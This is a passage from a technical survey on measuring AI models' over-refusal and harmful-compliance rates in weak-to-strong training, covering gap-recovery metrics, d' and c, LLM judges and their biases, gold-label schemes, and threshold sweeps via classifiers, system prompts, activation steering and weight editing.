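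Neither version measures where the student's threshold ended up, which is their drawback for a refusal policy. A student that refused 60% of harmless requests and helped with 0.2% of harmful ones would have the same d' as the improved student and the same PGR of 0.55, but few people would want to use it.

PGR on d' also assumes equal spread. If the labeler's curve had a slope of 0.6, a student that only moved along it to 10% over-refusal would score 0.11, more than the mixed student scores for a real improvement. An area measured from a full set of operating points avoids this problem.

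### Hypervolume

Researchers who train models to balance several goals often compare them by *hypervolume*. They pick a reference point that is worse than the models on every objective, then measure the size of the region that is better than that point but worse than at least one of the models' results. With two error rates and one operating point per model, each model's hypervolume is the area of a rectangle. If the reference point is 100% on both errors, the labeler's area is 80% × 80% = 0.64, the ceiling model's is 0.90 and the shifted student's is 60% × 92.4% = 0.55.

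These areas can serve as the scores in PGR. The shifted student then gets −0.33, even though it discriminates as well as the labeler. This happens because a rectangle based on one point is larger when the errors are balanced. The mixed student gets −0.04 despite its slightly better discrimination.

With this reference point, the hypervolume of a model's whole frontier equals the area under its curve, so the shifted student would score 0. The difficulty therefore comes from measuring a single point. When *APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, evaluates only a model's final version, it treats hypervolume as a rough measure of overall improvement, not of the range of trade-offs available.

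The reference point can matter even more. *Panacea* (2024) uses a fixed point that every solution dominates. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) takes the worst score among the compared methods on each objective and makes it worse by a tenth of the range. For the labeler, its five students and the ceiling model, this rule puts the reference point at 43.5% over-refusal and 21.5% harmful compliance. The labeler is only 1.5 points better than the reference point on harmful compliance, so its rectangle is very thin.

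| Student | PGR, d' | PGR, area under curve | PGR, hypervolume (reference at 100%) | PGR, hypervolume (reference from compared models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.02 |
| Improved | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Mixed | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Worse | −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.38 | 0.01 |

In the last column, even the worse student scores slightly higher than its labeler. If the experimenters add an unrelated model that refuses 10% of harmless requests and helps with 50% of harmful ones, the reference point for harmful compliance moves to 54.5%. The shifted student's PGR then drops from 0.02 to −0.59, even though the results for the student, its labeler and the ceiling model haven't changed. Fixing the reference point before the experiment at least prevents unrelated models from changing the PGR.

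### When the ceiling is no better than the labeler

Every version of PGR assumes that the ceiling model scores better than the labeler. With two error rates, this assumption can easily fail for one of them. Suppose gold-label training gives a ceiling model that refuses 22% of harmless requests, slightly more than the labeler's 20%. A student that cuts over-refusal to 10% then has a PGR of 10 ÷ (−2) = −5, while a student that doubles over-refusal to 40% has a PGR of +10. If the ceiling model refused exactly 20%, PGR would be undefined.

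Such a ceiling model may still be a good one that is just more cautious. If it helps with only 1% of harmful requests, its d' is 3.10, far above the labeler's 1.68. PGR on d' still works here and gives the improved student 0.62. Chance can produce the same problem. On a test with 250 harmless requests, an over-refusal rate of 20% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a two-point gap between labeler and ceiling could easily change sign on another test.

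Several gaps in Le and colleagues' results are this small. When they trained Qwen models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the labeler was right on 71.05% of test pairs and the ceiling model on 71.31%. One student scored 72.77%, for a PGR of 661.5%, and another scored 67.63%, for a PGR of −1315.4%, though their accuracies differed by only about five percentage points. Across three training runs, the labeler's and ceiling model's scores had standard deviations of 0.65 and 0.72 points, more than twice the 0.26-point gap between them, so even the sign of those PGRs is uncertain. Le and colleagues warn readers about this and report the raw accuracy gain beside each PGR.

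In one case from the same study, the labeler outscored the ceiling model. Qwen models trained on a different helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3, were evaluated on the Anthropic test, where the labeler scored 59.43% and the ceiling model 58.40%. One student scored 8.2 points above the labeler, and another scored 2.6 points below it. Their PGRs would have been about −8 and +2.5, ranking the worse student well above the better one. Le and colleagues sensibly reported only the raw gains for tests on unfamiliar datasets.

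Averaging over many tasks doesn't reliably help, because one task with a tiny gap can dominate the average. On one of Mallen and colleagues' datasets, about who wrote a given book, the bottom and top of the gap both rounded to 0.64, and PGRs ranged from −23.80 to 5.38. They therefore averaged the areas across datasets first and calculated PGR from those averages. This gave 0.75 for their best method, whereas a plain average of its 11 PGRs would have been 0.27. Burns and colleagues instead limited the influence of extreme values by reporting medians.

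A large negative PGR can also mean that a method really failed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports an average PGR of −337% for one method with a GPT-2 labeler and a small Qwen student, while most of the other methods were near 10%. Readers need the underlying scores to tell how much of that result came from a poor student and how much from a small gap.

### What to report together

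The most important figures are the two error rates of all three models on the same requests, and the numbers of harmful and harmless requests. They are enough to calculate every other measure in this section that uses single operating points. Raw rates are also useful because PGR can fall even when the student gets better. When Ye and colleagues combined several labelers by voting, their student's safety accuracy rose from 0.750 to 0.754, but PGR fell from 0.181 to 0.174 because the labels had improved too.

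The pair of PGRs is worth adding when the ceiling model is clearly better than the labeler on both errors. If the uncertainty in the gap for one error includes zero, the change in percentage points is a better choice for that error. PGR on d' or on the area under the curve should accompany the pair, with the measure named, because two PGRs with opposite signs are impossible to interpret without it. The change in c shows which way the threshold moved. A weighted sum belongs in the report only if someone has a decision to make and can defend the weights. Hypervolume adds little when the report has only two error rates.

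Any change in d' also needs a standard error. On a test with 200 requests of each kind, the standard error of the difference in d' between the mixed student and its labeler would be about 0.2 if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. That is larger than the student's gain in d'.

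## Gold labels for helpfulness and harm

The invented students had exact error rates because the examples assumed the right answers were known. In a real experiment, people or other models have to supply those answers as gold labels on both the requests and the responses.

A *request label* marks whether a model should refuse the request. The numbers of harmful and harmless requests in the test are the denominators of the two error rates. A *response label* records whether the model refused, gave safe help or gave harmful help. Experimenters need both labels because whether a refusal is right depends on the request, and because a model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still respond safely, for example by explaining how to recognize a phishing email when asked to write one.

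Responses also need a usefulness rating. Otherwise, a student could reduce its over-refusal rate to zero by answering every sensitive question with a few vague sentences, and these would count as safe help even though they are useless.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had models label each request as safe, unsafe or "dual-use" (open to both good and bad uses), then answer six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it refused, was safe and was helpful.

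### What a two-way scheme gets wrong

Many studies record only whether a model refused or complied. Suppose a labeler and its student each refuse 20 of 100 harmless requests and respond to 100 harmful requests as follows.

| Model | Refusals | Safe alternatives | Harmful help | Harmful compliance, two-way | Harmful compliance, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
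| Student | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 10% |

The student gives half as much harmful help as its labeler at the same over-refusal rate, but the two-way scheme makes it appear far more dangerous because it counts everything except a refusal as compliance. The student's d', calculated from refusals, would fall from 1.68 to 0.84, and c would rise from 0 to 0.42.

Counting safe alternatives as refusals would fix this example, but on harmless requests the same rule would count partial answers as over-refusals. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 318 harmless prompts and separated full answers from safe partial ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.29% of the prompts fully and 38.99% partly. Its over-refusal rate was therefore 43.7% if partial answers count as refusals and 4.7% if they don't.

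Whether partial answers count as refusals can even change the direction of a result. Aravindan and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity to make its refusals more selective. Over-refusal fell from 43.7% to 38.7% when partial answers counted as refusals, but rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, a difference of only three prompts, when they didn't. On harmful prompts, the researchers calculated attack success as 100% minus the refusal rate, so a safe alternative would have counted as a successful attack.

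Detecting refusals by keyword adds further errors. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, sorted responses into "accept" and "reject" using cues such as "can't" and "sorry". A response that begins by saying sorry about the user's illness and then answers the question could easily be misclassified as "reject".

### An audit of 21 models

The largest study to measure both errors with three response labels is *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, the 2026 audit of 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Al Hasan and Biswas collected more than 7.1 million responses to prompts from four collections:

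- OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless prompts that look risky and 655 harmful ones.
- XSTest has 450 prompts in all.
- ToxiGen has about 251,000 prompts concerning demographic groups, of which about half are toxic.
- BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia.

Two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, served as judges. Each sorted every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Evasive responses counted as refusals, while a response that corrected a harmful premise counted as safe compliance. The main results use the Llama judge. These are five of the models' results on OR-Bench:

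| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B refused about 14 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen-2.5-7B but did not give measurably less harmful help. DeepSeek-R1-7B almost never refused harmless prompts, but gave harmful help on nearly a third of the harmful ones. Airavata did badly on both measures.

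Across the models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, which Al Hasan and Biswas interpret as evidence that the errors are effectively independent. However, that result depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates have a correlation of about −0.38, so models that over-refused more tended to give harmful help somewhat less often. With so few models, this correlation could be due to chance, but its direction matches the trade-off Cui and colleagues found.

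The audit's XSTest rates may use the wrong denominator. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of all 450, and many are impossible as shares of the 250 safe or 200 unsafe prompts. If the denominator is wrong, the rates are too low. DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance on XSTest would be 28% of the unsafe prompts instead of the published 12.44%, much closer to its OR-Bench result.

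Labeling each request by subject showed differences that are not visible in the overall rates. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people. Airavata gave harmful help on 4.22% of the toxic ToxiGen prompts overall, but on 8.99% of those about mental disability.

### Judges agree more about refusal than about harm

Al Hasan and Biswas compared their two judges and found a correlation of 0.990 between over-refusal rates and a kappa of 0.847 between labels. The correlation between harmful compliance rates was only 0.356. For example, the judges put Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate on ToxiGen at 8.61% and 8.71%, but its harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and 1.12%.

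Most disagreements were about responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning followed by an answer. A refusal is usually obvious from the wording, but deciding whether help is harmful requires judging how much information is too much. The correlation may also be low partly because the rates are low. Most of the models gave harmful help on fewer than 0.3% of toxic ToxiGen prompts, so even small differences between judges can change the models' ranking.

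The audit doesn't establish which judge was more accurate. One of its authors checked 50 XSTest responses on which the judges supposedly disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those figures add up to 88, but they should total no more than 50, because a person can't agree with both judges on a response where they disagree. The audit's appendix also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to check.

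Other studies have found smaller gaps. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges matched the main refusal detector on 94% to 95% of responses and the main judge of harmful compliance on 85% to 91%. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) reports average agreement between pairs of judges of 89.5% on refusal and 87.5% on harm. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found almost no gap, with a kappa of 0.65 for refusal and 0.67 for unsafe compliance. Harm is often harder to judge consistently, but the gap in the audit looks unusually large.

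### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Judges don't all err in the same direction. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people checked a judge's labels on 500 responses. The judge had marked 43 safe responses as unsafe and 3 unsafe ones as safe. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of judges on human rights, several judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. For one judge, the ratio was at least 14 to 1 when it was given no worked examples.

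A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. If both are known, experimenters can correct a measured rate with a formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, took from medical screening:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

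The SARSteer judge flagged 183 of 186 unsafe responses (98.4% sensitivity) and passed 271 of 314 safe ones (86.3% specificity). Suppose this judge had scored the labeler, the improved student and the ceiling model from the earlier examples.

| Model | True harmful compliance | Measured harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 20% | 30.6% |
| Improved student | 10% | 22.2% |
| Ceiling model | 5% | 17.9% |

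For the labeler, the correction is (0.306 + 0.863 − 1) ÷ (0.984 + 0.863 − 1), which returns 20%.

PGR on harmful compliance is 0.67 with either column, because the judge's errors shrink both gaps by the same proportion. But the errors would lower d' even if the over-refusal rates were correct, from 1.68 to 1.35 for the labeler and from 2.56 to 2.05 for the student.

Over-refusal rates need the same correction, applied to refusals instead of harmful responses. If a judge correctly labels 95% of refusals and 95% of answers, a true over-refusal rate of 20% appears as 23%, but a true rate of 1% appears as 5.9%. In the second case, most of the counted refusals are answers the judge mislabeled.

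The correction also adds uncertainty, because experimenters must estimate sensitivity and specificity from a human-labeled sample. Lee and colleagues considered a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. At a measured rate of 30%, they needed about 200 human-labeled examples to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, however many responses the judge scored. The correction can also reveal when the estimated error rates don't apply. If the SARSteer judge flagged 10% of some model's responses, the formula would give a true rate of −4.4%, which is impossible. Unless that result was due to chance, the judge's error rates on those responses must differ from its error rates on the ones people checked.

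### When a judge is better at scoring one model than another

The formula is only safe for comparing models if the judge is equally accurate on each of them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened the gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at recognizing Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true difference.

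The same thing could easily happen with refusals. Suppose a labeler's safe responses are flat refusals, which a judge wrongly flags as harmful only 2% of the time, while its student's are partial answers, which the judge wrongly flags as often as the SARSteer judge flagged safe responses. If the labeler truly gives harmful help 20% of the time and the student 10%, the measured rates are 21.3% and 22.2%. The student appears slightly worse than the labeler even though it gives harmful help half as often. Experimenters therefore need human labels on a separate sample of responses from each of the labeler, the student and the ceiling model.

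### Judges related to the labeler or the student

A judge may also share the mistakes of the models it scores. In an earlier example, the labeler helped with 20 disguised scams and the student with 20 disguised hacking requests, so both had the same error rates. If the judge belongs to the student's model family and also misses disguised hacking, it will score harmful compliance at 20% for the labeler and 0% for the student. A student that has only copied the labeler's trade-off then appears to have greatly improved it.

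A judge related to the labeler can also make the student look safer than the labeler when it isn't. Suppose the labeler helps with 10 scams because it consistently fails to recognize them, and with 10 other harmful requests because of random mistakes. The student learns only the consistent error, and helps with 20 scams but no other harmful requests. Both models give harmful help 20 times, but a judge that also fails to recognize scams will count 10 harmful responses from the labeler and none from the student.

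No one seems to have measured whether judges favor similar models on refusals, but there is good evidence that they do on other tasks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the scores nine judges gave to models with those models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

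Training on a model's output can be enough to create a similar bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained students on responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge them. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged each other's students, each favored its own, by an average of 23.6% for one type of student and 27.9% for the other. Between GPT-4o and Llama there was almost no such bias. These were comparisons of general quality, but the bias was strongest on subjective questions, and judgments of harm are often subjective too.

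A judge from a third model family reduces the risk, but doesn't remove it if different families make similar mistakes. In the audit of 21 models, both judges scored models from their own families, and the published results include rows for the judges themselves.

### What the common datasets label

Few datasets contain all the labels that the measurement needs.

| Dataset | What it labels | What is missing for this purpose |
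|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The more helpful response in some pairs and the more harmful response in others | Both judgments on the same pair |
| CAI-Harmless | The preferred response for harmlessness | Any judgment of helpfulness |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | The more helpful and the more harmless response in the same pair | Whether the model should refuse the request |
| XSTest | Requests, as safe or unsafe | Labels for a new model's responses |
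| OR-Bench | Requests, most of them harmless but risky-looking | Labels for a new model's responses |

HH-RLHF contains choices that Bai and colleagues collected from two groups of workers, who judged helpfulness and harm in separate conversations. The two sets therefore differ in their requests as well as their labels, and a model's accuracy on each doesn't measure how it would handle a response that was both more helpful and more harmful than the alternative.

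CAI-Harmless covers only the harmlessness side of the trade-off. *Super(ficial)-alignment* used 4,000 of the dataset's pairs to train models on gold labels, 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for testing. In one condition, the student also trained on 4,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, but the test still measured only harmlessness. If the student had come to prefer refusals more, its test score could have risen, and the test would not have shown any loss of helpfulness.

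PKU-SafeRLHF is the most useful of the three preference datasets for studying the trade-off, because it identifies pairs in which the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. But a comparison shows only which response is better, so it can't reveal the threshold at which a model would refuse.

Experimenters can calculate error rates on XSTest and OR-Bench once a judge has labeled the responses. OR-Bench measures over-refusal far more precisely than harmful compliance. If both rates were 20%, the standard error would be about 0.14 percentage points on its harmless prompts and 1.6 points on its 655 harmful ones. XSTest is more balanced but much smaller, so its standard errors would be about 2.5 points on harmless prompts and 2.8 on harmful ones.

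### Requests on which careful people disagree

Some requests have no obvious right answer. Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous might be worried about a child in the house or might be thinking about suicide. A hospital and a children's homework service could reasonably choose different policies for the same question.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges disagreed widely about requests for decisions or advice in areas such as finance. Llama-3.3-70B labeled 80.94% of these requests safe, while Gemma-3-27B labeled only 12.71% safe and most of the rest dual-use. On requests about violence, self-harm and crime, all six judges labeled fewer than 10% safe. The disagreement about advice seems to reflect different standards more than carelessness. When the judges scored responses to the advice requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of them unsafe on the grounds that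 a language model shouldn't give such advice at all.

Human raters also disagree about harm. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), people who rated the severity of harm in models' written reasoning on a five-point scale gave exactly the same score 80.9% of the time. Judges matched people slightly more often, at 84.7%, but the sample had only 80 examples. Results also depend on the judge's harm cut-off. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), moving the cut-off by one step lowered the share of responses that counted as showing safety understanding from 62.7% to 56.9%. The share was 66.2% when people did the rating.

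Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that people agree or have some fixed way of settling disagreements, which isn't true of many datasets. Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so the labels combine many people's standards. Anonto and colleagues used automated classifiers to check that their prompts were harmless, but deliberately kept only borderline cases, with a combined safety score between 0.30 and 0.70. Careful people might well call some of these prompts harmful.

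Contested requests can determine whether a student appears better or worse than its labeler. Suppose a test has 100 clearly harmless requests, 100 clearly harmful ones and 50 contested ones. The labeler and student both make 20 mistakes in each clear group. The labeler refuses 20 of the contested requests and the student refuses 40, and both help with the rest.

| Gold label for contested requests | Labeler: over-refusal | Student: over-refusal | Labeler: harmful compliance | Student: harmful compliance |
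|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 26.7% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful | 20% | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |

The labeler dominates the student if the contested requests count as harmless, and the reverse is true if they count as harmful. The two models perform equally well on the clear requests, so the whole difference comes from a policy choice by whoever wrote the gold labels.

A majority vote among annotators would hide that choice, and dropping the contested requests would leave out the only real change in the student's behavior. A better approach is to calculate the two error rates from the clear requests and report refusal rates on the contested requests separately. In this example, those refusal rates are 40% for the labeler and 80% for the student.

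## Threshold sweeps and Pareto comparisons

Experimenters can use gold labels to measure one operating point for a labeler and one for its student. When the student makes one type of error less often and the other more often, they also need to know what each model would have done at other thresholds. They can find out with a threshold sweep, which runs a model at several settings and records both error rates at each.

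### Sweeping a classifier

A classifier gives each request a score, such as an estimated probability of harm, and refuses when the score is above a cutoff. Changing the cutoff doesn't change the scores, so one run of the model is enough to test every cutoff. Experimenters sort the requests by score and move the cutoff down the list.

Suppose a classifier gives five harmful requests scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones scores of 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

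| Cutoff | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.00 | 100% | 0% |

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an algorithm for this and warn about tied scores. Adding tied requests one at a time can make the curve look too good or too bad, depending on their order, so the algorithm should add them all before recording the next point. Ties will be common if the labeler is a person who rates requests from 1 to 5, since such ratings give only four cutoffs between refusing everything and refusing nothing.

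A sweep depends only on the order of the scores. A score of 0.7 may mean something different for the labeler than for the student, so the two models should be compared at the same error rate rather than the same cutoff.

### Dominance and random mixtures

One operating point can dominate another even if the two tie on one error rate. In the table, the cutoff of 0.50 dominates 0.75 because it gives the same over-refusal rate and much less harmful compliance. The points that no other available point dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, which here consists of the cutoffs 0.85, 0.50 and 0.25.

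A developer can also choose between two settings at random for each request. Using a cutoff of 0.85 for half of the requests and 0.50 for the other half gives an expected over-refusal rate of 10% and an expected harmful compliance rate of 40%, which no single cutoff achieves. Varying the split gives every point on the straight line between the two settings' results.

These mixtures make a useful minimum standard. Suppose a labeler normally refuses 28% of harmless requests and helps with 28% of harmful ones. At a stricter setting it would refuse 40% of harmless requests and help with 10% of harmful ones, and at a laxer setting those figures would be reversed. A student with both error rates at 26% dominates the labeler's normal operating point, but it is still worse than an even mixture of the labeler's stricter and laxer settings, which would have both error rates at 25%.

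Provost and Fawcett use the *convex hull*, the outer boundary after all such lines are filled in. A setting inside the hull is never the best choice, however serious each of the two errors is and however common harmful requests are. Random mixtures are less attractive for deployment, because a user could repeat a refused harmful request until the laxer setting came up.

### Finding a cutoff in a model that writes answers

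A chatbot produces text, so it has no visible score on which to sweep a threshold. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) added one to a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The model was trained on responses that began with one special token if they were refusals and another if they were answers. Its probability of producing the refusal token was the score, and the experimenters could choose how high that had to be before the model refused.

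The test set had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Varying the cutoff changed both the correct and the mistaken refusal rates without retraining. When the training data included harmless requests that resembled the ones to refuse, the model trained with markers reached a better frontier than one trained without markers. Many of the requests to refuse were not harmful, such as incomplete questions or tasks the model couldn't do, so this is not a frontier for harm alone.

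Changing this cutoff is close to a pure threshold change, because it doesn't change the model's scores. But the text after the marker doesn't always match it, so Jain and colleagues had another model judge the responses themselves. Adding markers also changes the training, so a study of weak-to-strong training would have to add them for the labeler, the student and the ceiling model, and check that they hadn't changed what the student learned.

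*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a score that needs no special training. It adds up the model's probabilities of producing each phrase in a fixed list of refusals, such as "I cannot". This takes little compute, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. It also doesn't provide the answer the model would have given if it hadn't refused, which experimenters need to measure harmful compliance at a laxer cutoff.

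### System prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Experimenters can rewrite it to make a model more or less cautious, even without access to the model's internal activity. But some instructions, such as one to think about the user's intent, might improve the model's judgment as well as change its threshold.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts from eight families. Each family had its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each included vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit prompts with a fallback rule for uncertain cases.

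The choice of family affected the threshold (c) much more than discrimination (d'). Gupta and Tanwisuth measured effects with partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. It was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d'. Average c was 0.553 with prompts that favored answering and 0.302 with prompts that favored refusing, and all 13 models had a higher c with the prompts that favored answering. Going from vague prompts to explicit ones with a fallback rule lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but had no significant effect on d'.

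These changes in behavior are modest. For a model with a d' of 2.37, about the average in the study, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing ones would raise over-refusal from about 4% to 7% and lower the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from about 26% to 19%. A sweep with similar prompts would therefore cover only a short stretch of the frontier.

The prompts changed measured d' as well as the threshold. Average d' was 2.46 with the answering prompts, 2.28 with those that favored clarification and 2.25 with those that favored relying on evidence. Some of the difference may come from the scoring. The clarification prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, and these counted as non-refusals even when the request was harmful. Unequal spread could also contribute, because it makes d' change with the threshold.

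To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each, of which at most ten were harmful. Gemini's d' of 4.08 was the highest in the study but is very uncertain. The main result doesn't depend on these three models. For the other ten, each tested on 850 requests, partial eta squared was 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d'.

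Gupta and Tanwisuth also plot a smooth curve for each model, which they calculated from the model's average d', assuming equal spread. They caution that these curves are not measured sweeps. The curves can't show whether a labeler's frontier crosses its student's.

### Steering toward refusal

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers record the activity on harmful prompts that the model refuses and on harmless prompts that it answers, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first to get a *refusal direction*. Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activity makes refusals more likely. Researchers can sweep the size of the multiple, called the steering strength, as they would a cutoff.

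Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, did this with 11 directions, each from a different kind of refusal. They plotted refusal and over-refusal together as the strength rose. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B with a direction based on general safety refusals. The d' values are calculated here from the published rates, with the log-linear correction.

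| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 2.27 |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 1.59 |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 0.41 |

Increasing the steering strength from 10 to 30 raised harmful refusals by two points and over-refusal by 34 points. If steering had moved only the threshold, and the spread were equal, the model would have refused over 99% of harmful prompts at strength 30. By the same calculation, d' fell between these strengths for all 11 directions.

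Joad and colleagues note that the gap between the two refusal rates closes at high steering strengths. That alone doesn't show a loss of discrimination, because both rates approach 100% whenever the threshold is low enough. The fall in d' is better evidence, but very unequal spread could also produce it. For unequal spread to explain the fall, the slope would have to be roughly 0.2 to 0.4, lower than the 0.5 to 0.65 that Cacioli found for two models on factual questions. Strong steering therefore probably reduces the model's discrimination somewhat.

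The unsteered model, in the first row of the table, scores 50% on both measures by construction, because Joad and colleagues built the test from 50 harmful prompts that the model had refused, 50 harmful prompts that it had answered, and the same numbers of harmless ones. The rise in d' from 0 to 2.27 therefore doesn't show that weak steering made the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

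Over-refusal also fell from 50% to 25% when the researchers began steering *toward* refusal, which no threshold change could do. This may be partly because they chose half of the prompts for having been answered wrongly by the model. If its responses to borderline prompts vary between runs, it will tend to do better on a second attempt. The results for Llama 3 8B fit this explanation. With no steering, it refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones, instead of 50% of each. However, those rates imply an accuracy of 59%, and the published figure for that setting is 71%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

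Testing each setting on an ordinary set of prompts would avoid the selection problem. Experimenters can then follow individual requests across settings to check whether any substitute for a cutoff moves only the threshold. As the setting gets stricter, a request may change from answered to refused, but it should never change back. A few reversals could come from randomness in the model's responses, so they should also repeat one setting and count how many requests switch between answered and refused.

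Steering can also affect the kind of refusal. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction taken from requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal in a sample of 25 prompts cited the model's own limitations. The general safety direction produced only refusals about safety or ethics. Counting refusals would not distinguish the two kinds.

### Mixing and editing model weights

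If two models have the same architecture, experimenters can average their weights (the parameters learned in training) and vary the share that comes from each. Mixing a cautious model with a permissive one this way may give a range of refusal rates. But the weights also determine everything else the models can do, so there is little reason to expect only the refusal threshold to change.

*SLIM* (2026), which merges models with different skills, illustrates the problem. Its merged Llama model scored 75.6 on safety but only 31.9 on multilingual quality. The method ranked first among 11 on average performance, but third on the average without safety. The safety score came only from harmful prompts. An appendix adds a test on 940 harmless prompts and averages the two results, but a cautious merged model and a permissive one can have the same average.

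A more selective approach is to edit only the weights most involved in refusal. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares such a method with several alternatives, allowing at most 10% over-refusal. Its edited models refused 92.8% of harmful prompts at 3.0% over-refusal, while the next-best method refused 89.0% at 4.4%. However, each method's frontier combines the best results from 30 pairings of a model with a category of harm, so a single model may not have reached all the points on it.

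The same caution applies to plots with one point per model. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) plots harmful compliance against over-refusal for many models and finds none with both harmful compliance below 15% and over-refusal below 2%. Such a plot shows which models currently do better on that test, but not what any of them would do at a different threshold, so it can't replace a sweep of the labeler.

Retraining a model with different data is another possible but expensive substitute. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), results from different training configurations fell close to a single line, along which gains in safety came with proportional losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Even training for both goals at once only moved the model to another point on the line. Each point is a separately trained model, so discrimination could have changed along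 with the threshold, even though the results look like a series of shifts with no improvement.

### Reading the OPIUM results

OPIUM, the method Aravindan and colleagues used to make refusals more selective, shows how much a few operating points can establish. They started with an ordinary refusal vector, a refusal direction added at a fixed strength. They adjusted it until the model's internal activity resembled the refusal-steered model's on harmful prompts and the unsteered model's on harmless ones. They kept the vector's length fixed so that the method couldn't succeed just by weakening it.

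The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. It counts partial answers as refusals and uses the published attack success rate as harmful compliance.

| Setting | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.7% | 32.5% | 0.61 | −0.15 |
| Refusal vector | 61.6% | 14.1% | 0.78 | −0.69 |
| OPIUM | 38.7% | 27.5% | 0.89 | −0.16 |

OPIUM dominates the base model because both of its error rates are lower. Neither OPIUM nor the refusal vector dominates the other, because the refusal vector leads to about half as much harmful compliance but far more refusals of harmless prompts. The values of d' and c suggest that the refusal vector mostly shifted the threshold, while OPIUM improved discrimination and left the threshold almost unchanged.

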